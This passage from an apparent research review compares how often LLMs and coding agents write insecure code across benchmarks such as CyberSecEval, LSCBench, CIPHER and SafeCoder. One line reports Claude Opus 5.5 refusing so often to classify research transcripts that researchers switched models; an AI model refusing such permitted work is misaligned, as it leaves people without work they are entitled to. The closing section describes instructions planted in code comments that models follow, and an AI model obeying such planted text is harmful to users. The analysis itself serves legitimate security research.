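### CyberSecEval 3 and the size of Llama 3

In July 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, in which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the original insecure-code tests on Llama 3 models and several competitors. They wrote that the results followed the earlier pattern, with models that had more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) producing more insecure code. The 2023 claim was slightly different, as it concerned the quality of a model's code rather than its number of parameters.

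The figures for the two strongest models they discuss are close:

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 30.55% insecure | 29.84% insecure |
| Instruction | 38.57% insecure | 35.24% insecure |

Wan and colleagues write that Llama 3 405B produced less insecure code on the completion tests, but its rate is the higher of the two by 0.7 percentage points, a difference too small to matter much. They give the detector's precision and recall as 96% and 79%, the same as in 2023, so they probably did not repeat the hand check on Llama 3's answers. If those figures still applied, 405B's true rate of insecure code on the instruction tests would be about 47%.

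Within the Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code less often than the 405-billion-parameter model. This is a better comparison of size than the 2023 one across three families, because the Llama 3 models share more of their design and training. But a larger model also memorizes more public code, follows requests more closely and produces more working code, and each of these could raise its insecure-code rate on these tests. Wan and colleagues see the result as a trade-off between quality and security, but they report no functional tests to show how much of the code each model produced both worked and was secure.

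Meta also had models that could have helped to isolate the effect of harmlessness training. In a separate phishing experiment, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not obscure what the models could do. Comparing the helpful-only and released versions of 405B on the insecure-code tests would have been much more informative than comparing Llama 2 with Code Llama, but their section on insecure code doesn't include that comparison.

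### Eight models with a separate measure of skill

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, provide a better test of the claim about skill. They gave eight instruction-tuned models Python tasks from three benchmarks. SecCodePLT supplied 1,071 tasks, most of them variations on a smaller set of expert-written problems. Another 121 came from SecurityEval and covered a much wider range of weaknesses, and the remaining 321 came from CyberSecEval.

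Each task targets a particular weakness, and CodeQL checks whether the model's answer contains it. Yan and colleagues also list each model's score on BigCodeBench, a separate benchmark that runs a model's code to test whether it works. Unlike BLEU, this measure of skill does not reward a model for copying an insecure original.

| Model | BigCodeBench score | Insecure, SecCodePLT | Insecure, SecurityEval | Insecure, CyberSecEval |
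|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.9% | 9.8% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.4% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 29.0% | 6.0% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.8% | 11.2% | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeekV2-16B | 36.8% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 18.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 37.6% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.1% | 7.7% | 12.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 15.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |

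The insecure-code rates here count only the weakness that each task targets, but many answers also contained other flaws. On the CyberSecEval tasks, for example, CodeQL found at least one weakness of any type in 37% of answers on average, compared with 17.6% for the targeted weakness.

The correlation between the BigCodeBench score and the insecure-code rate, calculated from the table, is 0.24 on SecCodePLT, 0.28 on SecurityEval and 0.50 on CyberSecEval. All three are positive, which is consistent with Meta's claim, but none is statistically significant by the usual test, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 with only eight models.

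The apparent relationship between skill and security depends heavily on both the tasks and the choice of models. Leaving out GPT-4o changes the correlation on SecCodePLT from 0.24 to −0.58, which would mean that better coders wrote more secure code. On CyberSecEval, leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.82.

The trend is strongest on Meta's own tasks, even though this study uses a different analyser and a different measure of skill, so BLEU may not be the whole explanation for the 2023 result. The tasks could lead models that remember public code or follow instructions closely to write insecure code. Broken code could also contribute to the trend, since Yan and colleagues did not test whether the answers to the security tasks worked. CodeLlama-7B had both the lowest BigCodeBench score and the lowest insecure-code rate on the CyberSecEval tasks, and some of its apparent security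 may come from programs that do too little to have the flaw.

Yan and colleagues conclude that models specialised in code generally wrote safer code, but the advantage shows clearly on only one benchmark, SecCodePLT. There the four specialised models (the two Code Llamas, StarCoder2 and DeepSeekV2) had an average insecure-code rate of 6.0%, against 10.9% for the general-purpose models. The averages on SecurityEval were close, at 20.1% and 21.3%, and on CyberSecEval the specialised models did slightly worse, at 17.9% against 17.4%. The SecCodePLT result is still the opposite of what Meta's 2023 comparison between Llama 2 and Code Llama would suggest.

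The two Code Llama models allow a cleaner test of size because they belong to the same family and have the same specialisation. The larger model was more secure on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval but less secure on CyberSecEval, where the difference was about 16 of the 321 tasks.

Yan and colleagues also found that newer models often wrote less secure code than their predecessors. GPT-4o's insecure-code rate was about twice GPT-3.5's on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval, but GPT-4o did slightly better on the CyberSecEval tasks. Their other example compares Llama 3 with Code Llama, which is built on Llama 2. Those two models differ in both generation and specialisation, so the comparison cannot show which one matters.

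Successive models also differ in their training data and instruction tuning, and presumably in their harmlessness training. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as a correlation and leave its cause to future experiments. This seems right, and it applies to the question about refusals too. GPT-4o's developers changed too much at once for its higher rate to be evidence that harmlessness training makes code less secure.

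Another experiment in the same study makes it harder to say which models write more secure code. Each model first listed five security weaknesses that code for the task might have, then received the task with its own list and an instruction to avoid them. With these hints, GPT-4o's insecure-code rate fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on SecCodePLT, from 25.6% to 13.2% on SecurityEval and from 17.1% to 8.7% on CyberSecEval. CodeLlama-34B hardly benefited, and its rate on SecCodePLT rose slightly, from 6.0% to 6.8%.

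On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o therefore went from being two and a half times as likely as CodeLlama-34B to write the targeted flaw to less than half as likely. Some of its more secure programs may not have worked, since this experiment had no functional tests either. But GPT-4o could evidently avoid many of the weaknesses that it otherwise included. At least for this model, the high insecure-code rate on ordinary prompts reflects its default behavior more than its ability to write secure code.

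## Whether stronger models write safer code in tests of 2025 and 2026

Meta's 2023 claim was that better coders write less secure code. Newer tests could also show that skill makes no difference to security, or that security improves with skill but more slowly than the ability to write working programs. These claims are easy to confuse because the same results can seem to support all of them. Suppose an old model produces working code on 60% of tasks and a new one on 90%, and a quarter of each model's working programs are secure:

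| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | 60% | 90% |
| Secure share of working code | 25% | 25% |
| Working and secure | 15% | 22.5% |
| Working but vulnerable | 45% | 67.5% |

The new model more often writes code that both works and is secure. But the share of its working code that is secure is unchanged, so its users also receive more vulnerable programs. That share is closest to what most people mean by safer code, though it can mislead if the new model also completes harder tasks.

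### Six agents on 150 real vulnerabilities

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on LSCBench, one of the hardest recent tests. Coding agents are models that can read files, run commands and check their own work over many steps.

The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Most come from public vulnerability reports, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. The agent gets three tasks for each vulnerability: fill in the functions that contained the flaw, write the whole files, and rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and attack it to see whether the vulnerability is back.

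Wu and colleagues ran the attack tests on the flawed code, the fixed code, and a copy of the flawed code with the fix pasted in as comments. They kept a vulnerability only if the fixed code passed and both flawed versions failed. An agent therefore can't pass just by including the text of the fix. A program that does not build fails both kinds of test.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Secure share on the 271 tasks all six completed |
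|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest functional-and-secure rate, but it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks out of 450, and each agent tried each task once. There is a clearer contrast between Kimi-K3, which got the most programs working, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which got the fewest but whose working programs were secure more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs were also secure more often on the tasks that all six agents completed, so the difference doesn't come from Kimi-K3 completing harder tasks. Across the six models, the correlation between the share of working programs and the secure share,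 calculated from the table, is −0.07. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction, but these results don't support the claim that better coders write less secure code.

The low rates don't mean that three-quarters of everyday agent code is vulnerable. Every task comes from a place where the original code had a serious flaw, and among the public vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues favoured those with large fixes in large projects. They also tested the models at a single point in time, so the gap between 90% and 25% can't show whether security is rising slowly or not at all. (Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and instructions. It finished in the middle of the field.)

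In one task, security depended on a small choice about how to run a system command. The agents had to rewrite a Java service that uses such a command to mount disks. Four passed the command's arguments to the operating system as a list. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into one string for the shell, so a disk path containing a semicolon and a second command would run that command too. All six programs passed the functional tests.

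Success also depended heavily on the type of weakness. The agents wrote working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, which often need only a check on a length or an empty list. They did so in 2.4% of attempts on tasks involving server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it should not, and in 0.7% of attempts on tasks involving flaws that expose private information. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well. If so, more skill should help agents avoid flaws such as missing bounds checks, but may not help them work out which data a page must hide when the instructions never mention it.

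Remembering public code may make the strongest models' code less secure. When the security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model, they found that Claude Fable 5 copied the original public code most often, including its flaws, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often did too. In a task from the image library libheif, five models wrote code that stopped when a list of references was empty. GPT-5.6 Sol's code omitted this check, as the original had, and crashed on every malformed image. This fits the worry that larger models remember more insecure code, but these two models still had the best overall results.

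LSCBench can't isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because its six models come from six developers and differ in nearly everything. Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts to Anthropic's content-safety rejections, which may come from a separate filter rather than the model itself. The effect on its score is probably small, because only 40 of its 450 attempts failed the functional tests for any reason. Even if rejections caused all 40 failures, and those programs would otherwise have been secure as often as the ones that passed, its functional-and-secure rate without rejections would be 27.6% instead of 25.1%.

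### Extra turns and larger tasks

Working for longer didn't seem to help agents write secure code, even though it gave them more chances to notice a flaw. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result). Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and secured fewer tasks. These models also differ in other ways, so comparing programs written by the same model is more informative. For most models, secure programs took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. Only Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 spent noticeably longer on their secure programs, and only when rebuilding a larger part of a project.

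Kimi-K3's attempt to write a tool that imports settings files suggests why. The agent wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug that affected corrupt archives. None of the checks used a malicious file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. More testing of this kind makes a program more reliable but not more secure.

Larger tasks made all the agents less likely to produce working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 84.0% when filling in functions to 61.3% when rebuilding part of a project, while Claude Fable 5's fell only from 93.3% to 88.7%. But the rate of code that was both working and secure rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5.

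In Wu and colleagues' figures, this rate fell for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 22.7% to 16.0%, and for GLM-5.3, from 24.7% to 22.0%, although they write that it was flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell because of broken programs. On the 75 vulnerabilities for which the model got all three tasks working, its rate rose slightly, from 24.0% to 26.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have improved because an agent that rebuilds a whole module can choose its own design, while an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding design, which had the flaw.

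### Vulnerable code elsewhere in the project

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) directly tested how existing code affects the code agents write. They took 20 known memory flaws from five C and C++ projects, removed the code at each flaw, and asked agents to write it again. Each task had a secure and an insecure version, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a safe pattern, such as a bounds check. An agent passed if the project built and a known attack input no longer crashed it.

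All five models wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by an average of 35.4 percentage points and a range of 25.0 to 49.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a pass rate of 91.0% in the secure version and 42.0% in the insecure one. In one task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, it read the same neighbouring file in both versions and included a bounds check only when that file had one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the test, also lost at least 25 points.

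These pass rates are inflated because Sun and colleagues checked only that the project built, not that the new code worked. The gap is still good evidence because both versions used the same task and attack.

The effect was smaller when agents didn't need the existing code. Sun and colleagues adapted 96 tasks from AutoBaxBench, which, like BaxBench, tests complete web applications by attacking them. Three agents wrote new applications in projects that already contained unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered the functional-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The changes were small and inconsistent when the neighbours' flaws were of types that could not occur in the new application. The agents seem to copy particular patterns, with little sign that insecure code makes them careless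 in general.

Sun and colleagues also summarise earlier results from this family of tests. BaxBench found exploitable flaws in applications written by the leading reasoning models of its day. Newer models write fewer, though still a significant number, which gives some support to the view that security is improving slowly.

Surrounding code can affect security more than the choice of model does. On LSCBench, the best and worst models differ by less than 10 points in the share of their working code that is secure. In the C and C++ experiment, a change to code elsewhere in the project shifted every model's score by at least 25 points. Anyone comparing a cautious model with a less cautious one would need to give both the same project.

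The agents could often recognize these flaws in their own code. Sun and colleagues asked three models to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the models identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, the models in 76.5% of cases cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere. Such explanations are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with the experiment's results.

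The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. If harmlessness training mainly taught models to add warnings without changing the code, warnings should be more common.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help classify the agents' transcripts so often that Sun and colleagues used an older Claude model for part of the analysis.

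### Asking for secure code

If models can recognise the flaws they write, a reminder might be enough to prevent them. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four agents, adding one sentence that asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working, without and with the reminder | Working and secure, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
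| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

With the reminder, three of the four models wrote almost as much working code as before, and a much larger share of it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share rose from 27.7% to about 53%. The reminder did little to prevent server-side request forgery or exposed information, where the agent has to work out an unstated rule.

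Sun and colleagues found a similar gain when they told models to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. On the C and C++ tasks, this instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate from 42.0% to 68.0% in insecure surroundings and from 91.0% to 100% in secure ones. It also substantially improved all three agents' web applications when there was no neighbouring code. However, an instruction to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between results in secure and insecure surroundings for all five models on the C and C++ tasks.

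Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, reported a much smaller benefit. They gave five older models 50 prompts and checked the answers with COBALT, an analysis system from Cobalt AI, the company they founded. They then added an instruction to follow good security practice, write production-ready code and guard against integer overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the space set aside for it. The share of vulnerable answers fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). It fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large and 8 for GPT-4o, did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose by 2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

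Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, also found little benefit from asking for secure code. Their benchmark has 150 cryptography tasks in Python, each in three versions. The neutral version doesn't mention security, the secure version asks for good practice and names mistakes to avoid, and the insecure version suggests a bad practice, such as turning off certificate checks. GPT-4o checked the answers for 58 types of flaw. Across seven models, the share of answers with at least one flaw fell from 74.2% on the neutral version to 71.7% on the secure one.

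| Test | What an answer had to do | Passed without and with a request for security |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Work and resist attacks on one known flaw | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol in insecure surroundings | Build and survive one known attack | 42.0% → 68.0% |
| Blain and Noiseux, five models | Contain no flaw that COBALT detects | 35.2% → 39.2% |
| Manolov and colleagues, seven models | Contain none of 58 types of flaw, according to GPT-4o | 25.8% → 28.3% |

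The size of the gain depends partly on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 21 points from the same sentence that gained DeepSeek-V4-Pro only one. Most of the models that gained little in the other two tests are older or much smaller.

But a model's age can't explain everything, because GPT-4o improved sharply when Yan and colleagues had it list likely weaknesses before writing the code. In Blain and Noiseux's test, which used one instruction for every prompt, GPT-4o's rate of vulnerable answers fell only from 66% to 58%. Yan and colleagues' hints were specific to each task, and the two tests also used different tasks and graders.

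Agents on LSCBench could read the rest of the project, build it and test their changes. Blain and Noiseux instead asked for complete code in a single answer without commentary, so a model could not go back and correct it.

COBALT also fails code for a flaw that is easy to overlook. Many of its findings concern lines like this one, which reserves memory for n whole numbers in C:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
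```

COBALT uses the Z3 solver to look for a value of n that makes the multiplication overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, such as 2^30 + 1. At four bytes per number, the program needs 2^32 + 4 bytes, but the 32-bit result wraps around to 4. The program then reserves only four bytes for more than a billion numbers, and writing them would overwrite other memory.

Blain and Noiseux describe such findings as formally proven to be exploitable, which seems too strong. The solver proves that the arithmetic can overflow under its assumptions, but not that an attacker can choose n. On an ordinary 64-bit system, the multiplication uses 64 bits and gives the right size. Blain and Noiseux did confirm six of seven selected flaws by running the code. Still, COBALT would fail a program for one missing overflow check, even if the model had responded to a security instruction by handling errors and checking ordinary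 inputs. The instruction made almost no difference on memory-allocation prompts.

Counting any flaw as a failure also hides partial improvements. CIPHER fails an answer if the judge finds a flaw of any type, so a model that fixes one of two flaws gets no credit. Manolov and colleagues report that the secure prompts often prevented the mistake they named, but the code still had other cryptographic weaknesses. LSCBench, by contrast, attacks one known vulnerability in each task, so fixing it is enough to pass.

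The small gains therefore don't contradict the large ones. Measuring how much each explanation matters would require testing the same models on the same tasks with each grader. The large gains show that several current agents can write much more secure code than they do by default. Harmlessness training could in principle change that default without teaching a model anything new about security.

### Cryptographic code and longer answers

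CIPHER's ranking of models appears to support the 2023 claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest vulnerability rate and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, had the lowest. The overall rates include results from prompts that suggest bad practices, so the results from neutral prompts are a better guide to ordinary use.

| Model | Vulnerable, all prompts | Vulnerable, neutral prompts | Flaws per answer, all prompts |
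|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.1% | 90.2% | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.7% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 77.1% | 76.1% | 1.10 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 76.2% | 71.3% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.9% | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 68.8% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.0% | 53.7% | 0.73 |

On neutral prompts, the four large commercial models average 79.6% and the three small coding models 67.0%, but most of this difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 Coder. GPT-5.1 did better than two of the three small models.

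Claude Sonnet 4.5 had exactly twice as many flaws per answer as Qwen2.5 Coder, but longer answers alone could explain the difference. A large model asked for a simple encryption function may add key storage, error handling and a command-line interface, and each addition can contain flaws. Claude's code would have to be about twice as long as Qwen's for the two to have the same number of flaws per line.

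Explaining the share of answers with no flaws at all takes a bigger difference. If flaws occurred at random along the code, at the same rate per line for both models, then:

```
share of answers without a flaw = exp( −flaws per line × number of lines )
```

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no flaws in 10.9% of its answers and Qwen2.5 Coder had none in 44.0%. If flaws occurred at random and at the same rate per line for both models, Claude's answers would be log(0.109) / log(0.440), or about 2.7, times as long as Qwen's. A modern chat model could plausibly write answers two to three times as long as a small coding model's. But these percentages can't confirm that difference without the lengths of the answers, and real flaws don't occur at random.

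The grading gives some reason to take the explanation seriously. When Manolov and colleagues checked the judge by hand, they found that it repeatedly and wrongly flagged functions that offered more than the prompt had asked for, such as hash algorithms besides the requested SHA-256. This error would affect models that add features more. But the scoring also counts a missing security step as a flaw, so a very short answer doesn't automatically pass.

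The judge agreed with experts on about 86% of 210 answers. Manolov and colleagues argue that the judge's errors mostly affect the absolute rates and leave the comparison between models intact, but that is doubtful if the errors depend on how elaborate the code is. They also describe the 210 answers as 9.33% of those judged, which matches the 2,250 answers from one model and not the 15,750 from all seven, so it is unclear how many models the check covered.

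CIPHER also doesn't test whether the programs work, so the small models' code may contain fewer flaws partly because it does less. The result is a reason to examine long answers from large models more closely, but it is weak evidence that skill itself makes code less secure.

### Old scenarios and a vendor's survey

*From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on unfinished programs that researchers had used in 2021 to test GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The team kept 17 Python scenarios, had 15 open-weight models complete each one 25 times, and checked the results with CodeQL. Between 10.4% and 37.4% of the valid answers were vulnerable, where "valid" means only that Python could parse the code.

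Vallez and colleagues conclude that the security of open-weight coding models has hardly changed in three years. Their table gives this some support, since Qwen3-Coder had a higher vulnerability rate than the instruction-tuned version of its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Coder (18.2% against 11.5%). Larger models were not safer either. CodeGemma, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, and CodeLlama 70B Instruct had the highest. Post-training seems to have mattered more than size, as the instruction-tuned version had a lower rate than the base model in four of six families.

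Seventeen scenarios are too few for a precise ranking, however, and small changes in wording can reverse a result. Vallez and colleagues also rewrote the scenarios as ordinary requests, one of which was for a web page that greets the user by name. CodeLlama 34B wrote vulnerable code in all 25 attempts with one wording of this request and in none with another that meant nearly the same thing. The first wording led it to set up a page template without protection against malicious input, and the second to use a function that adds the protection automatically.

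Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) has the longest record of progress on a single test. The test has 80 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, a model completes a function that could contain SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), log injection (which lets an attacker forge log entries) or weak cryptography. Veracode sells security software, including the scanner that graded the answers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-generated code needs checking.

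The average security pass rate was 56% for the 11 models tested in summer 2026, compared with 55% in the first edition. Across the series of more than 100 models, large models averaged 53%, and medium and small ones 51%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Specialised coding models and general ones scored about the same, at 51% and 52%. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the 2026 group, 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier.

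Veracode's survey is the best evidence that the security of generated code has stayed the same, because it covers several generations of models with the same kind of test. Veracode contrasts this with the share of answers that are valid code, which has reached nearly 100%. But writing valid code takes little coding skill, and the survey has no functional tests, so it can't show how security has changed relative to the ability to write working programs.

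The average also combines pass rates that varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% on cryptography, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the other two would score 50%, close to the 50–53% that six of the 11 models scored. Further progress on SQL injection and cryptography can therefore barely raise the average.

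Veracode attributes the failures on cross-site scripting and log injection to a limit in the models' architecture, because avoiding these weaknesses requires knowing where data comes from, and a single function does not contain that information. But Veracode's test withholds the rest of the program. On LSCBench, where agents can read the whole project, they did better on cross-site scripting than on SQL injection, the reverse of Veracode's result. About 35% of working programs were secure on the cross-site scripting tasks and 24% on the SQL injection tasks. LSCBench has only six cross-site scripting and eight SQL injection vulnerabilities, and they were chosen to be difficult. Even so, a model that reliably writes a parameterised query in a short exercise may still leave SQL injection in a real project.

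## Comparisons of base, aligned and refusal-removed models

Comparing two models built on the same base, with harmlessness training as the only difference, would test that training more fairly than surveying many developers' models. Few researchers have had such a pair. Most have compared models that also differ in other ways, which limits what they can conclude about harmlessness training.

### An aligned model and an uncensored one

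*Exploring the Generation and Detection of Weaknesses in LLM Generated Code* (Vasiliauskas, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines whether aligned models write more secure code. It starts from a list of 58 CWE types and has one handwritten prompt for each of 55 of them. The prompts are neutral. For example, one requests code that queries a database using a user's input, without suggesting a safe or unsafe way to do it.

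Five models answered each prompt once. Vasiliauskas read every answer and marked it secure, insecure or unclear, looking only for the weakness that the prompt targeted.

| Model | Alignment, according to its documentation | Secure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Aligned | 47% |
| Dolphin, built on Mixtral 8x7B | Trained to be uncensored | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | Not specified | 41% |
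| CodeLlama 34B, tuned by Phind | Not specified | 31% |
| StarCoder2 15B Instruct | Not specified | 21% |

On 55 prompts, 47% is 26 secure answers and 45% is 25, so the gap between the aligned model and the uncensored one is a single prompt. (The five percentages fit whole numbers out of 58 better than out of 55, so Vasiliauskas may have divided by the full list of weaknesses. The gap is one prompt either way.) A rough 95% interval on the gap is:

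```
± 1.96 × √( 0.47 × 0.53 / 55 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 55 ) ≈ ± 0.19
```

The true difference could therefore be anything from about 17 points in Dolphin's favour to about 20 points in Llama 3's. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, and comparing the models prompt by prompt might narrow the range somewhat. Vasiliauskas concludes that there is no visible link between alignment and secure code. That describes the figures fairly, but a large effect in either direction is still possible.

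Even a more precise estimate of the gap would be hard to interpret, because the two models have different base models. Dolphin's developers started from Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, which is smaller than Meta's Llama 3. Dolphin's training could have made its code much more or much less secure than its base model's, and this comparison would not show it. Mistral's own chat version of Mixtral 8x7B would have been a better comparison, but the thesis includes only the larger Mixtral 8x22B, which gave slightly fewer secure answers than Dolphin.

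None of the models refused a prompt, so refusals did not distort these scores. Most answers contained no warning, and Vasiliauskas found that less aligned models such as Dolphin, and small ones such as StarCoder2, gave fewer warnings. This fits the idea that harmlessness training adds caveats without changing the code. However, StarCoder2 gave no warnings because it wrote almost nothing except code, which probably reflects the format of its training examples. The pattern also had exceptions, such as when the prompt asked for a database password in a configuration file. Dolphin warned about the danger, while Llama 3 described the design as "a great way to keep your credentials secure".

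To test whether the models could also recognise weaknesses, Vasiliauskas took 47 flawed snippets from the CWE list, rewrote them to make memorised answers less likely, and asked each model whether they contained a weakness. StarCoder2 often did some other task instead of answering, but the other models flagged nearly all of the snippets. So these models could recognise types of weakness that also appeared in the code they wrote.

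However, all 47 snippets were flawed, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. The lack of clean snippets is a serious gap because the model judges in Dai and colleagues' study also flagged nearly every clean program. Sun and colleagues' later result is better evidence for the same point because agents had to name the specific bug.

### Base models before and after instruction tuning

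Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version rules out differences between base models as an explanation for the results. He et al. did this for six models in their work on SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code. For each base model, they also trained a version on ordinary requests and answers, with no security examples.

The test had 60 short scenarios, such as hashing a password or reading a requested file. Each model wrote 100 programs per scenario, and CodeQL checked them for the weakness that scenario targeted. He and colleagues discarded programs that did not parse or compile. They measured coding skill separately with HumanEval, a set of small programming problems with functional tests.

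| Base model | Secure code, before → after tuning | HumanEval, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% → 62.9% | 14.9% → 20.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% → 68.3% | 21.2% → 30.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% → 66.6% | 28.6% → 36.8% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% → 69.9% | 51.2% → 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% → 59.2% | 13.4% → 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% → 63.1% | 27.2% → 35.2% |

All six models wrote secure code more often after ordinary tuning, by an average of 6.5 points. He et al. reasonably emphasise how insecure the tuned models remained, but the improvement matters when assessing what later training does.

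The models that improved most on HumanEval also gained most in security, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two gains, calculated from the table. Phi-2 and Llama 2, which did not improve on HumanEval, gained about 3 points in security, while the other four gained 7 to 10. Six models are a small sample, but the pattern supports the suggestion that training for helpfulness makes code more secure by favouring programs that work. It is also the opposite of what Meta's 2023 claim about better coders would predict.

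In Meta's comparison of Llama 2 and Code Llama, the models differed in both code training and safety training. Comparing the base models better isolates the effect of code training, because the base version of CodeLlama-7B is Llama 2 7B with more training on code, and neither model had safety training. The extra training raised the HumanEval score from 13.4% to 28.6%, but raised the share of secure code by only 1.2 percentage points.

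A few scenarios can change these averages a lot. For StarCoder-1B, tuning raised the share of secure programs from 35% to 100% in one scenario about loading a YAML settings file, and from 28% to 100% in a nearly identical one. Loading such a file unsafely can run code hidden inside it. If every scenario counts equally, these two account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.3-point gain. In a scenario about a web link, tuning lowered the secure share from 99% to 14%. Instruction tuning seems to change which library calls and idioms a model uses, and the average depends on which of them the test includes.

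The prompts also differed slightly. A base model received only an unfinished program to continue, while a tuned model also received a written description of the task. Some of the gain could come from that description.

These results concern instruction tuning and provide little evidence about harmlessness training. The three coding models were trained on 33,000 programming examples, and the three general models on 18,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models. A few of those conversations may contain refusals, but He and colleagues did not choose them for that reason.

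Their results for two developers' own chat models are slightly more relevant to the question. CodeLlama-Instruct-7B, which Meta trained partly on safety examples, wrote secure code 63.1% of the time. That was more often than its base model (57.0%) but less often than the version that He and colleagues tuned on programming examples alone (66.6%). Mistral-Instruct-7B scored 54.7%, about the same as its base model and well below He and colleagues' version (63.1%). The choice of training examples clearly matters, but the developers' examples differed from He and colleagues' in many ways, so the safety examples may not have contributed to CodeLlama-Instruct's lower score.

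### Ordinary tasks and planted instructions

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, compared newer models, including three pairs that each share a base model. They report that, on average, 86.5% of the code from four base models was vulnerable, compared with 84.5% from six instruction-tuned models.

In that part of the test, the unfinished program already contained an instruction to do something insecure, of the kind an outsider might plant in code that a programmer later copies. The averages therefore measure how often models follow a planted instruction. They don't show how often models write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. They don't quite measure compliance with attacks either, because the user hasn't asked for help with one.

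The same models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with no planted instruction. These results bear more directly on everyday code:

| Pair | Vulnerable on ordinary tasks, base → tuned | Vulnerable with a planted instruction, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
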